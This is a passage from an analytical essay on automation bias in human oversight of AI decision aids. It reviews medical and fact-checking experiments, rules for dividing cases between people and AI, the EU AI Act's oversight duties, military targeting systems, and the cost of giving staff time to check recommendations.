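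Physicians may also have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. Someone who accepted every green recommendation and rejected every red one could score well without examining any evidence, but would be misled wherever the light was wrong. The researchers had inserted the errors by hand, and three other models could probably spot many of them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models may make the same one and mark it green. To find out whether physicians were checking, a trial would need to include some wrong recommendations with a green light.

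### Explanations that help and explanations that reassure

The highlighted routes in the maze experiments reduced over-reliance by making suggestions easier to check. Medical explanations are harder to check than a route through a maze, so they may only reassure people. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

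Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. They followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses, compared with between 25% and 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. These similar rates do not support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

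Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. The reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. A separate analysis that adjusted for advice quality still favoured the reasoning, so it may have some benefit.

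The list of five diagnoses looks more dangerous. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose that diagnosis in 63% of cases if the explanation was correct and in 80% if it was not. A list may seem complete and discourage people from considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the wrong answers on the lists may also have been more convincing.

Giving people sources may be more useful than giving them reasons. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites a question-answering experiment in which people over-relied less on a language model when its responses listed sources. Sources help only if people open them and can judge them, which takes time.

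### Dividing cases between people and machines

If people add nothing to some decisions, an employer could let the machine make them and save human effort for the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) presents a method for choosing which cases to hand over. The method applies to decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true or false.

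The AI first has to give a calibrated probability, so that about 80% of the statements it rates at 0.8 really are true. The researchers then show people these probabilities and measure how often they classify statements correctly at each level. They call this share V(x), where x is the probability people see. Accepting the AI's more likely answer would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone whenever

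V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

When the AI gave a statement a 0.81 probability of being true, people in the experiment were right about 79% of the time, while accepting "true" would be right 81% of the time, so the AI should judge these statements. At 0.57, people were right about 64% of the time and the AI's answer only 57%, so people should judge those.

The same curve can be used to decide whether to show people the AI's probability. Suppose the probability is 0.24 for half the statements and 0.81 for the other half. People who see these figures get about 73% and 79% right, an average of 76%. They would get about 63% right if they saw only the average probability for every statement, so showing the exact figures was better in this experiment. If precise figures made people stop thinking altogether, the curve would have a different shape, and withholding some of the figures could be better.

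Researchers can use the method to predict results from one curve instead of testing every possible arrangement. It assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system presents it or which cases the system has already removed.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this in two stages. In the first, 1,501 people each checked 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with probabilities from GPT-4o. They could search the internet and earned money for accuracy. The results implied that the AI should decide alone when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The table also shows how the AI would have done alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person saw.

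| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |
| People decide and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide and see one of three rounded probabilities | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
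| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |

The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 percentage points of these results. Dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than giving them all to either. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the others made almost no difference.

People put in less effort when the AI's ratings were confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true. This looks like automation bias, but it did little damage. Seeing the AI's probabilities barely changed the quality of people's own information overall, although it lowered that quality slightly for statements the AI rated as probably false.

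The larger problem was under-reliance. People would have done better to accept confident predictions, but they often overruled them because they were too sure of their own findings. A rule that forces people to check confident predictions more carefully might not help unless it also makes them less sure of their own conclusions.

### Whether dividing cases would free professionals' time

In the fact-checking experiment, dividing the statements between the AI and people cut average human time per statement by more than half, from 44.6 to 20.0 seconds. The AI handled about 55% of the statements, and people spent about as long as before on each of the others. An employer could use the time saved to reduce working hours or to give people roughly twice as long for each statement they still handle. The experiment did not test whether the extra time would make them more accurate.

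A hospital would probably save less time. Classifying scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and automating it saves time only if nobody has to review the AI's decisions. Skipping that review would be hard to accept at the accuracy in this experiment, where by a rough calculation about one in six of the decisions the AI made alone was wrong. A hospital would have to set much stricter limits on automation, which would leave more cases for its staff. The method allows for this, because the hospital can count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm when it calculates which cases to automate.

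The remaining cases would also be harder. Participants were right about only 64% of the statements that the AI was uncertain about. A shorter list without easy cases could still be more tiring per hour. Doctors would also lose practice with ordinary cases and have fewer chances to notice that the system had started to fail. Returning a random sample of the cases the AI was confident about to doctors would help with both problems. Parasuraman and colleagues found a similar benefit in the flight simulator when they temporarily returned an automated task to people.

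Professionals may also use the AI's predictions differently from online participants. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier study in which radiologists judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Dividing the cases could still help such radiologists, but a hospital would have to measure its own doctors' accuracy before setting the limits.

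Better AI increases the saving and weakens the case for keeping people involved. Using the same curve for human accuracy, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to the internet. The model alone classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best division would give people only 13.9% of the statements and raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people made every decision after seeing the model's probabilities, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. An employer who requires a person to decide every case would lose both the time saving and some accuracy, unless the professionals are much better than these participants at knowing when to overrule the model.

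## What laws and organisations require

Some employers will have to act on automation bias regardless of their view of the experiments. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mentions the bias in its rules on human oversight. A declaration on military AI endorsed by dozens of states also mentions it. Both rely mainly on awareness and training, and neither sets a minimum time for checking advice or a limit on caseloads.

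### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's oversight rules cover systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Others are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

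The EU AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

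Deployers have a more general duty under the European Commission's *Article 26*: they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention automation bias.

Neither article mentions time or caseload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lawyer could still argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, because someone with two minutes for a file that takes ten to read cannot oversee much. Deployers also have to follow the provider's instructions, which could limit each reviewer to 40 cases a day. But a company that sells software by promising faster work has little reason to set such a limit.

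None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and already applies.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
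| Assign oversight to competent, trained and supported people (Article 26) | Deployer | The same dates |
| Take measures to support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Both | Already applies |

The National Law Review lists medical devices among the regulated products, which means that much of the diagnostic software in hospitals has until August 2028 to comply. The Commission may also limit how Article 14 applies to such products where existing safety law protects people at least as well, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

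A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A private clinic could therefore buy a system in 2029 that does not comply with Article 14. *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for certain systems that public authorities use.

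Employers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI literate. They now have to support staff in developing that literacy, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change partly by the burden on smaller companies. Even a modest requirement can therefore meet resistance, and a legal limit on caseloads would cost employers far more than a training course.

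### Laux and Ruschemeier's criticisms

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, argue that the EU AI Act gives the explicit duty on automation bias to the provider of a system, who has less control over the causes of the bias than the deployer. Psychologists have linked the bias to tiredness, training, accountability, workload and task difficulty, as well as system design. The provider controls the design and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors. For example, a company that sells radiology software cannot reduce the number of scans a radiologist has to read.

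They also expect some providers to treat the duty as a requirement to tell users that the bias exists. A car recall that CSET describes shows that a notice may achieve little. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer feature might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The company sent a software update with more prominent alerts and a way to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could read a summary of the changes or skip it, and they received no training. The American road safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

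Laux and Ruschemeier think a warning would not satisfy the law. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so on their reading a provider has to take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. They add that deployers should share this duty wherever they control the causes of over-reliance, so it could cover training and perhaps caseloads. Their reading is sensible, but a provider could reply that the Act requires awareness, and that a person who has read and understood a clear warning is aware.

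Enforcing the duty would be difficult on either reading, because a single wrong decision rarely proves that automation bias caused it. In Goddard's pooled figures, people made errors 54% of the time with bad computer output and 42% without it. If the bad output never prevented an error, the probability that it caused any particular one was

(54 − 42) ÷ 54 ≈ 22%

A court applying a "more likely than not" standard could not attribute any particular one of these errors to the computer without further evidence.

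The result is very different for tasks that people do well alone. Skitka's students missed an average of 2.44 events with the aid and 0.18 without it, so the same calculation gives about 93%. Proof from a single decision is therefore hardest to obtain in difficult work such as diagnosis, where people often make mistakes even without an aid.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that courts rely on psychologists, who could review the conditions of oversight and look for signs of inattention in the timestamps of decisions. Deployers that control the system's automatic logs will have to keep them for at least six months. If a log shows that a caseworker approved a 20-page file after four seconds, the caseworker did not read it. A log that shows four minutes proves much less, since the caseworker may have looked at the pages without taking them in. Logs can also provide evidence about the employer, because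 someone who decides 400 cases in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, however conscientious they are.

A regulator can also look for a pattern across many cases. CSET reports that the American road safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a role, and concluded that the design did not keep drivers engaged enough. An inspector could examine a hospital's or a bank's decisions in the same way.

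In some fields people will disagree about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment system whose provider promises that it will select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the rate for women is 75% of the rate for men. An overseer who lets this stand may be deferring to the system, or may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate is not evidence of unfairness.

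Laux and Ruschemeier's last concern is overcorrection. A provider that fears a fine for encouraging over-reliance could express doubt about every output. Overseers would then reject some good advice, which would harm the provider's customers and the people those customers make decisions about. They suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as people keep control. Overcorrection is a real danger in principle, but the warnings in Vicente and Matute's experiments did not make people noticeably worse at accepting good advice.

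The Act also leaves a gap. Article 14 does not apply if a provider decides that a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review. But people who over-rely on such a system may let it make the decision anyway. The provider classifies the system itself, before it goes on sale. It must register the system and document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see.

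### The case for requiring awareness

The best defence of the awareness duty is that it is cheap and every provider can meet it. A provider can write one explanation of automation bias for all its customers without knowing how many cases each customer's staff handle. Parliament and the member states could hardly have set a single caseload for recruiters, radiologists and police officers. Giving 500 overseers a ten-minute lesson takes about 83 hours of staff time, while halving their caseloads requires 500 more people.

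The duty also does not prevent an employer from improving working conditions, and it may help staff to demand improvements. Employers will have to inform workers' representatives before they introduce a high-risk system in the workplace, and a union negotiating over workloads could point out that the law treats over-reliance as a danger.

The evidence also favours caution about stricter rules. Warnings and training have modestly reduced commission errors, though not consistently, and there is little direct evidence that lighter workloads do better. A law requiring smaller caseloads everywhere would certainly be expensive and might bring little benefit.

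These are good reasons to have an awareness duty, but not to rely on it alone. A cheap measure can do harm if it replaces a better one. A manager might treat a completed online course as proof that oversight works and then raise the caseload. Like the warned recruiters in Kupfer's experiment, an organisation could rate its decisions more highly without improving them.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose a compromise in which the technical standards that will support the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be better, but they expect legislators to find that too expensive to require for every system.

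This would let the duty change as evidence about workload accumulates, without amending the Act. It would not settle what a provider should do when studies conflict, as they do on deadlines. A standard could then at least require the provider to test its system at the pace it expects customers to use, and to publish the results.

### Training and speed in the armed forces

The AI Act does not cover systems that exist only for military purposes. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, developed by the United States, sets out ten measures for states that endorse it. One is to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand what it can and cannot do and can reduce the risk of automation bias. Training those who approve its use matters because a commander may never see the evidence behind a recommendation.

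The other measures cover matters such as legal reviews, supervision by senior officials, testing and the ability to deactivate a system. None mentions how long people have to decide or how many decisions they make. The measures are not legally binding, and 32 states had endorsed them by 1 November 2023 (Lieber Institute, 2023). Nearly 60 had done so by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

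Kahn and colleagues also quote a broader provision from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons. Its provisional text of May 2025 calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Unlike the training provision, this wording could cover staffing and workload.

Armed forces are adopting decision-support systems partly to work faster. Twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used one called Maven to identify targets, and performed comparably to an Iraq War targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. During the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders within minutes, rather than the hours or days it had previously taken.

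These figures do not show that anyone spent less time checking targets. Software can save time by collecting and combining data, which could leave people more time to judge the result. But some of the 2,000 staff may have noticed errors while they handled the data, and 20 people cannot examine everything that 2,000 did. An investigator would need to know how long people spend on the evidence for each target, and how often they reject wrong targets, to tell whether Maven has made checking better or worse.

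Such information is hard to obtain during a war. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that generates potential targets, suggested that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and write that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, longer reviews by operators would not have addressed the main decision, which their commanders had already made.

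Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a US congressional hearing in September 2026 raised concerns about this pace and said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Training could help an officer question a recommendation, and the West Point cadets' results are encouraging, but a trained officer still needs time to check it.

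More time is not always available. A crew facing an incoming missile may die if it waits, whereas a planner choosing a building to strike next week can usually take another hour. A rule on how long to spend checking would have to distinguish between these cases, perhaps by requiring a longer review whenever delay would not endanger anyone.

### Patriot and AEGIS

CSET compares two American air-defence systems to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage reliance on automation. The army's Patriot and the navy's AEGIS both detect, track and identify aircraft and missiles. Both can either leave the decision to fire to a person or launch missiles automatically unless a person intervenes.

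The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot missile system, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Critics of the army's training objected that crews practised rote drills instead of exercising judgement. Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War, which gave crews a reason to trust it.

In 2003 the Patriot system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, including the two aircraft shootdowns described earlier. In some of them it was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a target it had misidentified, so requiring human approval for each shot was not enough to prevent these errors. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found faults in the software, displays and procedures, and in how the army operated the system.

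The navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual told crews that the equipment for distinguishing friends from enemies might be malfunctioning, and advised them to have as many aircraft as possible look at an unidentified contact.

This approach did not prevent mistakes either. In 1988, the USS Vincennes was using AEGIS when its crew shot down the Iranian airliner mentioned earlier, killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported a descending military aircraft, although the system showed a climbing civilian one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had suggested there might be an attack that weekend.

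The comparison shows that two organisations can use similar technology in very different ways, so over-reliance is not simply a property of the machine. It also shows that a policy of favouring human judgement can fail when the machine is right. It cannot show which policy is safer without data on how many aircraft each service identified and how often its crews accepted wrong identifications or rejected right ones. Those rates cannot be calculated from four famous accidents, which also happened 15 years apart in different kinds of fighting.

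The case study also cannot separate the effects of doctrine, staffing and training, because the two services differed in all three. CSET explicitly excludes time limits, workload and stress. The case study is therefore a good source of ideas for organisations, but it does not show whether sailors would have done better with more training or with a lighter workload.

### Rules on staffing and checking time

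The AI Act contains one rule about staffing. Under the European Commission's text, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requires staff time as well as awareness of automation bias.

Having two people check a match helps more when they make different mistakes. Suppose each would accept 30% of the system's false matches. Both would accept only 9% if their errors were independent, but still 30% if the same resemblances always misled them both. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than individuals, although the second student in each pair also had arithmetic to do. To benefit from the rule, a deployer should hide the first person's answer from the second.

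Lawmakers may waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Officers at a border post that checks thousands of travellers have reason to want the exemption, but a wrong match there can lead to a person's detention.

A hospital, court or benefits office could also set its own rules on review time. A minimum time per case is easy to enforce because software can record it, but reviewers may simply wait until it has passed. A limit on daily cases lets reviewers decide which cases need longer, though they may spend the spare time on other work. Reserving an hour a day to re-examine a random sample of decisions without the system's advice would reveal how often reviewers accept errors, but it would correct only the errors in the sample.

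An employer with many offices could evaluate such a rule by introducing it in a few offices each month, in random order, and comparing them with the offices that don't have it yet.

Data protection law gives employers a further reason to find out how closely their staff check advice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the score was decisive for the lender's final decision, even though a person had the power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making what the court would consider automated decisions. An employer whose staff approve almost every recommendation within seconds would have difficulty showing that its decisions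 are not automated.

### Who pays for checking

Time for checking is hardest to protect when an organisation bought the system to save time. Suppose a benefits office handles 60,000 applications a year at ten minutes each, or 10,000 hours. With an AI recommendation, staff need two minutes per application, which saves 8,000 hours. Adding three minutes for a proper check would use up 3,000 of the hours saved.

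If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, the office receives 1,200 bad ones a year. If the longer check raised the share that staff catch from 40% to 60%, it would prevent 240 wrong decisions, each requiring 12.5 hours of extra checking. If the share rose only to 45%, it would prevent 60, each requiring 50 hours. There is too little evidence on how much people gain from extra time to judge which figure is more realistic.

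The office may see little benefit even in the better case. If correcting a mistake on appeal takes two hours, it is cheaper for the office to let mistakes happen and wait for complaints. Applicants bear most of the harm, since they may miss rent payments while they wait or never appeal. The doctor in the earlier prescribing example had a similar reason to skip checks, but here the employer decides how much checking the staff can do.

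Such harm can be severe. CSET cites the British Post Office, which trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. As a result, 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted. The system did not use AI. The people it harmed had no say in how carefully anyone checked it.

Staff can also suffer if they are answerable for every decision but have no time to examine the evidence. The employer would have a stronger reason to provide that time if it were liable for wrong decisions and could not pass the blame to the person who clicked "approve". The provider could also be held responsible if it advertised a pace of work too fast for people to check the output.

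An organisation can address part of the problem before buying a system by including checking time in its estimate of the savings. With the three-minute check, the benefits office would still save 5,000 hours a year. If a proper check took eight minutes, the office would save no time, and the system would be worth buying only if it improved the decisions.
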